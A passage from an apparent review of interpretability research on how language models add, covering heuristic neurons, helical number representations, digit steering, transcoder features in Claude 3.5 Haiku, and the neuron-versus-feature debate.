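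The study also applied the labelling method of Nikankin and colleagues to the shared neurons. The table counts the labels these neurons received on bare addition. The counts can exceed the number of neurons because one neuron can have many labels.

| What the label describes | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern of the result | 808 | 631 | 124 |
| Remainder of the result | 596 | 490 | 166 |
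| Range of the result | 387 | 247 | 92 |
| One exact result | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| Any property of the operands | 491 | 439 | 295 |

Almost four fifths of the labels concern the result in the largest model, compared with a little over half in the smallest. This could mean that smaller models have fewer neurons that respond to properties of the finished sum, although the template can contribute to result labels, as described above.

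The labels are less stable across formats than the neurons themselves, so a neuron that matters in every format can look like a somewhat different heuristic in each. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 594 of the 784 shared neurons received a label. Of these, 53.9% had exactly the same types in all three formats, compared with about 5% for shuffled labels. The average exact-match rate across the four operations was 30.6%.

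### Steering the digits of an answer

Ablation can only damage an answer, but if a group of neurons favours answers that end in 7, it should also be possible to use the group to change an answer's last digit from 6 to 7. Du, Zheng and colleagues tried this in Llama-3-8B in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (2025). They selected the 320 neurons with the largest patching effects on addition, a tenth as many as Nikankin and colleagues had kept. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons made no difference.

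They defined heuristics only for the digits of the result, ten for each place. With the original labelling method, only 66 of the 320 neurons matched any of these heuristics. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 91%, because they left out ranges, remainders and all operand properties. Still, it suggests that looking only at a neuron's strongest prompts misses much of what the neuron contributes to a digit.

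Du and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to read each digit of the answer from the activations of all 320 neurons. It was over 90% accurate for each place, and they used its weights to rank the neurons for every digit. To change a final 6 into a 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero, then set the top 50 for 7 to their average activations on sums that end in 7.

Averaged over all pairs of digits, this method worked on 81.4% of sums for the ones place and 68.1% for the tens place. For the hundreds place, it used 100 neurons and worked on 39.0%. As described, success requires only that the answer have the target digit, not that the other digits stay unchanged.

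Final digits that are four or five steps apart, counting 9 and 0 as neighbours, were often the hardest to exchange. Changing an 8 into a 7 worked 99.9% of the time and changing a 9 into a 0 worked 99.4% of the time, but changing a 9 into a 4 worked only 21.9% of the time. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the model used ten unrelated rules. Du and colleagues suggest a link to the helical representation of numbers that other researchers have proposed, but they did not test it.

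Adjusting the neurons for the operands' last digits as well helped with some difficult pairs and raised the success rate for changing 9 into 4 to 35.3%. The method also corrected 213 of the model's 388 errors in the ones place. This shows that the neurons can produce the right answer, but the model can't use the method to correct itself, because someone has to choose the target digit.

Steering the ones digit was less successful in the other two models, averaging 49.4% in Llama-3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama-3-70B. Strong control over the ones digit may therefore depend on the model or on how many neurons are selected.

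### Separate neurons for separate digits

*Modular Arithmetic* proposes that neurons in the middle and later layers form groups for the units, tens and hundreds. Using 1,000 three-digit additions without carries, it calculates a Fisher score for each neuron at each place, which measures how well the neuron's activation distinguishes between pairs of operand digits in that place. A neuron scores highly for the units if it responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both involve 7 + 1, but differently to sums with other units digits.

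In Llama-3-8B, an average of 60.3% of a layer's MLP neurons belonged to one of these groups. This is far more than the 1.5% in Nikankin and colleagues' circuit, because the larger figure includes neurons that carry information about a digit whether or not they strongly affect the answer.

To test the groups, the researchers copied one group's activations from one sum into another. Copying the units group from 123 + 562 = 685 into 123 + 456 = 579 should give 575. The table gives averages for Llama-3-8B over 200 pairs of sums. The first two columns show changes in probability, in percentage points, and the last shows how often the model's answer switched to the expected one.

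| Group copied | Original answer | Answer with only that digit changed | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | −78.9 | +30.9 | 51% |
| Tens | −57.3 | +22.8 | 33% |
| Hundreds | −77.0 | +45.6 | 68.5% |

The expected mixture of digits from the two answers gained more probability than any other mixture in every case, which supports some separation between the digit places. But roughly 25 to 30 percentage points of probability went to numbers that are not a mixture of the two answers, so the swaps also disrupted the calculation. The researchers report the best of seven thresholds for each group, which makes the results look somewhat better than a threshold fixed in advance would. In Llama-3-70B, the answer switched only 15 to 33.5% of the time.

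The swaps also don't show where the addition happens. The Fisher score measures a neuron's sensitivity to the operands' digits, but a neuron can be sensitive to them without computing their sum. If the units group partly serves to pass the operands' units digits to later neurons, copying it would change the answer's units digit even if other neurons did the adding.

Carries are the main difficulty for any scheme that treats the digit places separately. The researchers copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. This raised the probability of 572 much more than that of 582, which includes the carry. They conclude that the model probably handles carries elsewhere, but their experiments do not identify where. Without carries, the groups could not add most pairs of numbers correctly.

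The researchers think heuristic neurons may be fragments of these groups. In plots of the highest-scoring neurons, they found one in the units group that responds to even results and another in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. Many heuristics fit this reading, since parity and the remainder after division by 5 depend only on the last digit. Others fit less well. Neuron 9208 promotes results from 250 to 259, which involves both the hundreds and the tens, and whether a three-digit number is divisible by 8 depends on all its digits. The plots cover only a small sample, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

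### When a set of heuristics amounts to an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a robust algorithm such as column addition, but the two may not exclude each other. For example, a model could have 30 neurons, one for each possible digit in the units, tens and hundreds places of the result. Each neuron would fire exactly when the sum has its digit in its place, and would add 1 to the score of every number with that digit there. If the sum is 158, three neurons fire and 158 scores 3, while every other number up to 999 scores at most 2.

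This invented bag of 30 rules gets every sum up to 999 right, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. It is also far more compact than a table of stored answers, which would need an entry for each of the 500,500 ordered pairs of operands with such sums. If an algorithm is a fixed procedure that gives the correct output for every input in its domain, these rules are an algorithm. Unlike column addition, they would not work on longer numbers, but a model that must answer in a single token could not give longer answers anyway.

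Most of the difficulty is now in explaining when neurons fire. To fire when the tens digit of the sum is 5, a neuron needs information that includes any carry from the units, so some earlier step must have worked out that digit. A label for a result heuristic records which property a neuron responds to but doesn't explain that earlier step.

Any one of the parity neurons in the previous section's toy networks would look like a heuristic on its own, but a single formula describes larger groups built on the same principle. Finding heuristics in individual neurons of Llama-3-8B therefore doesn't rule out a common formula for groups of them. The circular pattern in the steering results is a reason to look for one.

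Nikankin and colleagues first tested whether models make errors because their heuristics leave gaps, and found no support for this explanation. An unsystematic bag of heuristics should have such gaps. It might contain good rules for results near 250 but few for results near 370, and so fail on the second range because no rule applies.

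## Digits, circles and helices in pretrained models

If whole groups of neurons follow a common formula, that formula must work on some representation of the numbers. Several researchers have therefore studied the vectors that represent numbers in the residual stream, both at the operand tokens and at "=" once the model has computed the sum. They disagree about how these vectors are arranged.

In the simplest description, the vector represents a number as a single value and moves steadily in one direction as the number grows, so 37 lies between 36 and 38. In a second description, the vector represents each digit separately, with the 3 of 37 in one set of directions and the 7 in another. The third description is a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods. On the helix, 37 is some distance along the line, 0.7 of the way round a circle that repeats every 10 numbers,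 and 0.37 of the way round one that repeats every 100.

Whether a model stores a number's digits or only its value affects how much noise it can tolerate. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the example of 120 with an error of 1%. A model that stored only the value might output 121. If it stored digits, such a small error would change nothing, because each digit would still be closer to its own position than to the next one.

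### Evidence for separate digits

Levy and Geva first examined the mistakes Llama 3 8B made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals up to 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, whereas noise in a single value should produce answers close to the right one. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it was not the units digit.

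They also asked the model which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in one digit. If the model compared noisy values, it should have made the most errors when only the units differed. Its accuracy was 94% on those pairs, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed.

These results are evidence against the model relying only on a single noisy value. They do not establish that it uses separate digits, because an inaccurate long wave in the sums of cosines described earlier also leaves the last digit correct and makes the answer wrong by exactly 10.

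The more direct evidence comes from probes. For each decimal place, Levy and Geva trained a probe to turn a number's vector into a point on a circle, with the digit d at

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

They used the numbers up to 2,000 and held back 200 of them for testing. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. Averaged over layers from layer 3 on, accuracy was 0.91 in Llama 3 8B and 0.92 in Mistral 7B, even though Mistral splits numbers into digits and Llama mostly does not. Among probes of the same kind trained for the digits of other bases, base 5 reached about 0.7 and no other base exceeded 0.16. A probe for the whole number, using one circle with 2,000 positions, was right less than 1% of the time.

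That last comparison is a harsh test of the value account, because neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. A vector could contain a good estimate of the value and still fail.

It is also hard to tell separate digits from a helix with the probes. The units-digit circle is the same as the helix's circle with a period of 10. A probe could also recover the tens digit perfectly, given little enough noise, from a model that has only a circle with a period of 100 and no separate representation of the tens digit. If the probe turns that circle back by 4.5 numbers and divides it into ten steps, the numbers 30 to 39 fall between 2.55 and 3.45, and all of them round to 3.

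Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles by changing a number's position on them. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the number's position on one digit's circle at layer 3, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10 and, for the tens digit, turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable change along a straight line succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the low rate of exact success means the model may also represent the number in other ways, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

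### Placing a number on the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the helix in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They model the vector for a number a as

helix(a) = C B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine numbers:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The first entry is the straight line, and each later pair is a position on a circle. The matrix C, which the researchers fit to the model's activations, assigns a direction in the residual stream to each entry. For a = 7, the list is

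B(7) = [7, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.90, 0.43]

The circles are easier to follow as fractions of a full turn. The next table gives the positions of 7, 6 and their sum.

| Part of the helix | 7 | 6 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Circle with period 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Circle with period 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Circle with period 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Circle with period 100 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

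In every row, the entry for 13 is the sum of the other two, minus any whole turn (0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, which leaves 0.3). Adding two numbers on the helix therefore means adding their turns on each circle, as the Clock algorithm does.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums with operands from 0 to 99. The models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them, respectively. GPT-J had solved only 23% in tests by Nikankin and colleagues, but those tests used operands up to 300 and had no instruction in the prompt, while Kantamneni and Tegmark included a short one.

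The researchers chose the helix's periods partly by judgement. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 vanished when they included 361, although later tests suggested that the model does use this period. They added a period of 100 because the long waves were strong and because people count in tens. They also restricted the helix to numbers below 100, because the main direction of variation among GPT-J's number vectors has a sharp break at 100.

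The helix could fit the vectors well even if the model doesn't use it. In the main test, the researchers took a prompt with the wrong first operand and replaced the vector at that operand's token with the point on the fitted helix for the right one. They measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they also tried inserting the real vector for the right operand, and a version of that vector reduced to the nine directions in which the vectors vary most. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

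| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the real vector's effect. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. On the last three tasks, the nine main directions did better than the helix, so the vectors contain something useful for those tasks that the helix doesn't capture.

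The circles alone, without the line, recovered 82% of the effect on addition. The size of a number could still matter, because the circle with a period of 100 also represents size, and one of that circle's two directions overlaps with the line. A line alone seems far too imprecise for addition. The researchers fitted one to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997) and used it to add. For answers up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

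### From two helices to one in GPT-J

At the "=" position, the nine entries of B(a + b) also describe GPT-J's vectors well. In some layers, a point on the helix for the sum restored the right answer better than the 27 main directions of the real vectors did.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then asked which parts of the model produce this helix. Eleven attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the operands' helices to the "=" token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, which mainly feed later layers, build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to write the answer to the logits. In support of this division, the helix for a + b accounts for an increasing share of each MLP's effect from layer 14 to layer 18, and fits the MLP outputs less well from layer 19 on.

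The neurons show the same change. For each of the 4,587 most influential neurons, the researchers fitted the input to the activation function with a sum of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, using the helix's four periods for the waves. The fits rely mainly on a and b separately for neurons before layer 19, and mainly on a + b for later ones. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with these fits and held all other neurons at their averages, the model kept about 75% of its accuracy with the real inputs.

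They conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm. Their evidence is much stronger for the calculation's inputs and outputs than for the step between. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication of waves that the Clock identity requires. A network that used the Pizza algorithm would also start with circles for the operands and end with waves in the sum. One way to distinguish the two algorithms would be to check whether the strength of the sum's waves depends on a − b, as it does in the toy Pizza networks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum was a weaker substitute for the real vectors, and they suspect that this model uses other methods as well.

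When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, that number was 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too small were no more common when the units digits required a carry, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause. The researchers attribute the errors to the step from helix to logits. The strongest wave in that step usually has a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer also score highly. The logits also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which favours the smaller of the two.

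### Shared neurons for sums, months and weekdays

Llama-3.1-8B has a way to multiply that GPT-J's MLPs lack. Each of its neurons computes

m = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are two learned vectors and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If g · x depends on one operand and u · x on the other, the neuron multiplies a function of a by a function of b, as the Clock identity requires.

Feucht and colleagues found this arrangement in about 17 of the 28 layer-18 neurons described earlier, when the model answered questions about months, weekdays or hours. In neuron 8887, for instance, one factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The arrangement doesn't appear on plain sums, the task it would best explain. There, both factors respond to both operands in all 28 neurons, possibly because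 the operands have already started to combine before layer 18.

Questions about months test the circular account, because language models also arrange the names of the months in a circle. Feucht and colleagues found that the model they studied doesn't go halfway round that circle to find the month six months after August. Circles of 12 months and 7 weekdays are present at the tokens for those words, but at the last position they become reliable only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has combined the two inputs. In layer 18, the last position holds circles with the decimal periods 2, 5 and 10.

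As described earlier, the model seems to compute 6 + 8 first and only then turn 14 into February. To test this, the researchers trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the residual stream that determine the answer, then copied the values along those directions between prompts. Copying from months questions into ordinary sums made the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. When the values came from two questions whose answer is September, the model output 9 for one and 21 for the other. Copying the other way, from "6 + 8 =" into a months question, produced February.

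This also explains some failures. The model answers wrongly when asked for the month twenty months after October. Yet in 63% of the tests on such failed questions, copying the internal result into a sum revealed the correct total, which is 30 in the October example. In those cases, the error must come from converting the total back to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

The next table gives the model's accuracy on questions that go no further than one full cycle. The last column gives its accuracy when only the 28 neurons remain active in the layer-18 MLP.

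| Question | Full model | 28 neurons set to zero | All others in that MLP set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The 28 neurons clearly matter for all three kinds of question, although accuracy without them stays well above chance. Only 16 of them write strongly to the directions that carry the answer for months, and only 15 do for weekdays. The neurons with the longest periods are not among them, as one would expect when the sums are small.

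Feucht and colleagues also changed the circles directly. They trained probes for the waves on ordinary sums, then used the probes to set the waves in a question about months to match a different total. On average, the answer moved to the intended month. But they had to make the waves ten times as large as normal, and the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". For weekdays, the copying experiments made sense only if Monday counts as 5, while setting the waves worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers have no good explanation for either numbering.

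### How far the circular account extends

Waves in number representations have also been found in models other than GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The same 63 frequencies were the strongest in every model's number embeddings, which was not true of the embeddings of other tokens.

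They also built a probe that combines many sine waves to pick one whole number from 0 to 999. On numbers in ordinary text, it was more than 90% accurate in most cases across all layers of six models, even though the test numbers were not in the training set. The exact value that Levy and Geva's whole-number probe failed to recover is therefore available, but reading it requires combining several circles. Such a representation holds both a number's value and its digits.

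The exact shape remains in dispute. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the same three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. At the "=" position, they compared several candidate shapes for each of about a hundred quantities, such as an operand, a carry or the units digit of the answer. The evidence clearly favoured one shape in 338 cases, and that shape was always a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus. But the plain helix they tested had only one period, while the original had four, so the result refines the earlier account more than it contradicts it.

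A second result casts more doubt on claims about digits. After finding a shape for one quantity, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions that carry related quantities and fitted the shapes again. A quantity passed the test only if this strengthened the evidence for its shape over a smooth curve without waves. It failed in 81% of 1,330 cases, including every case involving the answer's digits or the carries. A circle for the units digit might therefore only reflect another quantity that determines the digit. The test is strict, though, because a shape fails even if much of the evidence for it remains, and a digit is very unlikely to pass when one of the related quantities completely determines it.

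Removing the directions of a fitted shape lowered addition accuracy by an average of 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia and 2.0 in Llama. These averages include early layers, where removing any shape made little difference, but the smaller drop in Llama is consistent with the helix fitting the sum less well in that model.

The clearest limit to the circle explanation comes from *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026), which studied sums up to 99 in Gemma 4 12B, a larger model that writes its answers digit by digit. From about layer 35 of 48, the model's activations form a visible circle ordered by the last digit of the result. The researchers found the 22 directions that control the answer and kept only the 11 most closely aligned with periodic waves. These 11 recovered 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% for the equivalent directions in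 Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the control over Gemma's answer therefore lies elsewhere, which a plot of the activations would not have shown.

Juan and colleagues also separated the nine directions that select the digit Gemma is about to write from the 13 others. They replaced the contents of the 13 directions with those for an answer with a different second digit, such as 57 in place of 52. The first digit stayed the same, but the model's top choice for the next digit changed to match the replacement in 77.6% of cases. Gemma 4 therefore already has the second digit when it writes the first. Earlier probes found little trace of the last digit at that point in Gemma and Mistral, but they tested older models on three-digit answers.

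Longer numbers produce another structure. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, which also works digit by digit, add three ten-digit numbers. In the last layer, the activations form ten clusters, one for each digit the model might write next, as they would in almost any model that predicts digits. Within each cluster, the activations also divide according to the carry from the columns to the right.

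The carry is always a whole number, but the activations seem to follow a continuous quantity. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so this quantity is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the carry is its whole part, 1. At 0.99, a slight overestimate would produce a carry where there should be none. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the model's errors to noise near such thresholds, which makes a digit wrong by one. In the hundreds place, that is an error of exactly 100 in the number as a whole. Qwen's errors would therefore look much like those that Levy and Geva found in Llama, and like GPT-J's errors of 10, although in GPT-J carries do not appear to be the cause. Similar mistakes need not mean that two models add in the same way.

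### Are heuristic neurons and circles the same thing?

In some cases, the two accounts plainly describe the same behaviour. A neuron that fires on even results follows a wave with a period of 2. A rule about last digits or remainders corresponds to short waves, and a rule about a broad range of results corresponds to a long wave. A label such as "tens digit 5" may also describe the peak of a long wave. The top numbers for neuron 9208 in Llama-3-8B are 254, 255, 253, 256 and 250. All but the 250 are in the order that a smooth hump centred between 254 and 255 would give them.

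Kantamneni and Tegmark found more systematic evidence in GPT-J. When a neuron's input mainly follows a wave in a + b with a certain period, its output template often has the same main period. This is the same kind of match between firing pattern and template that defines a heuristic neuron, but between the periods of waves. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also match in this way, since each group fires with a certain period and writes to the circle with the same period.

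The circles also account for why the neurons' contributions agree on the right number, which a list of heuristics leaves unexplained. If the neurons of one period write arrows that add up to the position of the sum on a circle, their contributions agree because of how the group is arranged. This arrangement would also explain why Du and colleagues found it so hard to change a final 9 into a 4, which lies exactly opposite 9 on the circle with a period of 10.

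Enough waves can add up to any firing pattern over a finite grid of operands, so a good fit is informative only if it needs few waves. The formula for GPT-J's neurons meets this standard reasonably well, with 27 adjustable numbers per neuron against 10,000 operand pairs. But replacing the neurons' real inputs with the formula's values loses about a quarter of the accuracy. The researchers also found that the neurons' effects on the logits were periodic but too complicated to describe with simple trigonometric functions.

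Some heuristics also fit the formula poorly. A neuron that fires when the two operands are equal depends on a − b, but the formula contains waves only in a, b and a + b. A neuron labelled with a single result would need many waves to produce one narrow peak. Both kinds come from Llama-3-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the Llama neurons described by Nikankin and colleagues have different patterns from those they saw in GPT-J. The circles have little effect on the answer in Gemma 4, so they can hardly be what its neurons have in common.

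The two accounts may also describe successive stages. The MLPs that build the sum's helix in GPT-J are in layers 14 to 18, and the 28 neurons are in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The heuristic neurons whose templates directly raise the answer are mostly in later layers, with examples in layers 24 to 31 of Llama-3-8B. If the stages are successive, a late neuron can respond to results from 150 to 180 because earlier neurons have already placed the sum on a set of circles. This would explain how the neuron detects the result, which labeling it a result heuristic does not.

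Researchers could test this version in a single model by removing only the wave with a period of 2 after layer 18. Later neurons with parity labels should then stop responding differently to even and odd results, while those with range labels should change little. If both kinds were affected equally, or neither was, the late heuristics would depend on something other than the circles.

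## Whether single neurons are the right unit of explanation

Much of the evidence so far describes MLP neurons one at a time, which makes sense only if a single neuron is a meaningful part of the computation. The architecture gives some reason to think so, because the activation function acts on each neuron's input separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, so that their activations are 1 and 0. If we instead rotate the pair (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU is applied, and the network applies it along the neurons. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis because, apart from details of normalisation, we could rotate it and all the weights that connect to it without changing the model's answers.

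Studying neurons also takes little compute, because nobody has to train a second network to find them. Their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, apart from constant terms.

But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes an apparent example, neuron 10677 in layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The neuron's influence on the output separates sums that end in 1 from all other sums almost perfectly. Yet an automatic description, based on the ordinary text that activates it most, mentions the word "and" before lists. A researcher who saw only the sums would give the neuron a label that covers a small part of what it does.

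### Superposition and two kinds of interference

One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition. A language model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it may spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. This is possible because a space with d dimensions has room for far more than d directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, although at most d can be exactly perpendicular.

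When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features can interfere with each other. Suppose it stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature has a strength of 1, measuring along the other two directions gives −0.5 for each, even though neither of those features is present. This crosstalk is called superposition interference. With a third dimension, the network could avoid it.

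Template interference could be just as useful in a network with unlimited dimensions, because the model needs it to find the answer. On "7 + 6 =", for example, a neuron for odd numbers and a neuron for the range 12 to 14 together raise 13 above the other candidates.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses "interference" in two senses. In its account of addition, several lines of computation "constructively interfere" to give the answer, but in its discussion of weights, interference is a nuisance to remove.

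### Learned features in place of neurons

If concepts are spread over many neurons, researchers can try to learn better units from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained for this purpose. For a vector x from the model, it computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

where f is a long list of feature activations and g is a function such as ReLU, which sets many of them to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ is close to x while only a few features are active. Each feature then has an output vector, a column of W_dec, just as a neuron does.

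Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, instead used a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of network that Goodfire later trained on GPT-2 small. The transcoder predicts the MLPs' outputs, so its features can replace the neurons. The model with these features in place of its neurons is called a replacement model.

The replacement is imperfect. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, the error was about 11.5%. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model's replacement on its own, its top next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

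To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each MLP's output back as an error term and fix the attention weights at their original values. The two models' outputs then match exactly, but the models could still compute them in different ways. The researchers draw an attribution graph of how the active features affect one another and the output. They treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features' contributions in the original model.

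### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku on a range of tasks, including completing the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku was a commercial product rather than a small language model, but its method of adding is still informative because Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their 18-layer model, though with less clear patterns.

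The graph has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit.

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | near 57 | ends in 9 |
| Both operands | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Neither path determines the answer alone, but a last digit of 5 and an estimate of 92 are together enough to choose 95 over 85 and 105. This suggests how a model could add without a separate carry step. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to only 8, but an estimate of the whole sum already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

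The features in the middle row are called lookup features, because each links a combination of inputs to a property of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the network needs them because of the restriction on linear neurons described earlier. A feature's inputs on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a feature that is active on both sums of 5 must also be active on at least one of the other two. A general detector for 5 therefore takes at least two steps, and lookup features provide the first.

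The same argument applies to a ReLU neuron, but not to Llama's gated neurons. If s is the sum, and one factor of a gated neuron receives s − 4.5 and the other receives 5.5 − s, the product is positive when s is 5 and negative for every other whole number. A model with gated neurons could therefore need fewer separate lookup steps, which is one reason some details may not carry over from Haiku.

Interventions on the original model support the claim that it uses two paths. The researchers reversed the features for an operand ending in 6, setting them to the negative of their normal values. This suppressed the later last-digit features but left the approximate-size features mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which keeps the 9 in the tens place and has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the operand ending in 9 gave 91, however, not the 92 expected if the model used the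 remaining 6 twice. Reversing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about 5 numbers.

Ameisen and colleagues note that many of these features resemble the heuristic neurons of Llama-3-8B. They also relate the two paths to the long and short periods of GPT-J's circles. But some important features respond to operands or sums that start with particular digits, and simple waves do not describe those features well.

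After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues also asked it how it got the answer. Haiku described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the 95 in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in text and learns to do arithmetic separately. The mismatch is good evidence against taking such explanations at face value, but weaker evidence that Haiku never carries, because the graphs capture only part of what the model does.

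### Addition outside explicit sums

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token is the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through later features was strong enough to change the prediction.

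The feature is also active in an astronomical table where earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so it is likely to end at minute 45. It is active, too, in a column of costs that rise by a nearly constant amount. In all these cases the model must first work out that it should add, and which numbers to add, but Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does so.

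A sum can also be an intermediate step. Haiku correctly continues the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Features for 4 + 5 raise the score of 9, as they would in a plain sum, but here they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other contributions have to outweigh the push towards 9. Someone who looked only at the direct effect of the features for 4 + 5 on the logits would take them for a mistake.

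These results show an advantage of studying features across a wide range of text. The Llama-3-8B experiments comparing bare sums, stories and code also found shared neurons, but a researcher had to choose those formats in advance. The Haiku examples came from looking at where a feature was active in existing text. These examples are still selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

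### The case for returning to neurons

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Arora and colleagues disputed the belief that neurons make bad units for circuits. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the next word should be "have", not "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the important units for each of four sentence types, and 40 other pairs to test the choice.

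To rank the units, they estimated how much each contributes to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, m. For a unit with activation v, the score is

score = Δv × ∂m/∂v

where Δv is the change in activation between the singular and plural versions of the sentence, and ∂m/∂v is how quickly m changes with v. To calculate this rate, their method treats the normalisation, the attention weights and part of each activation function as constants. For a neuron in the last layer, the rate is simply the difference between two entries of its output template, so the score extends the template calculation to neurons that work through later layers.

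About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and with about 200 the choice was nearly identical to the full model's. Removing those 200 nearly eliminated the preference for the correct form. These totals include only MLP neurons, not the attention heads that move information between words, and they count the same neuron twice if it appears at two positions.

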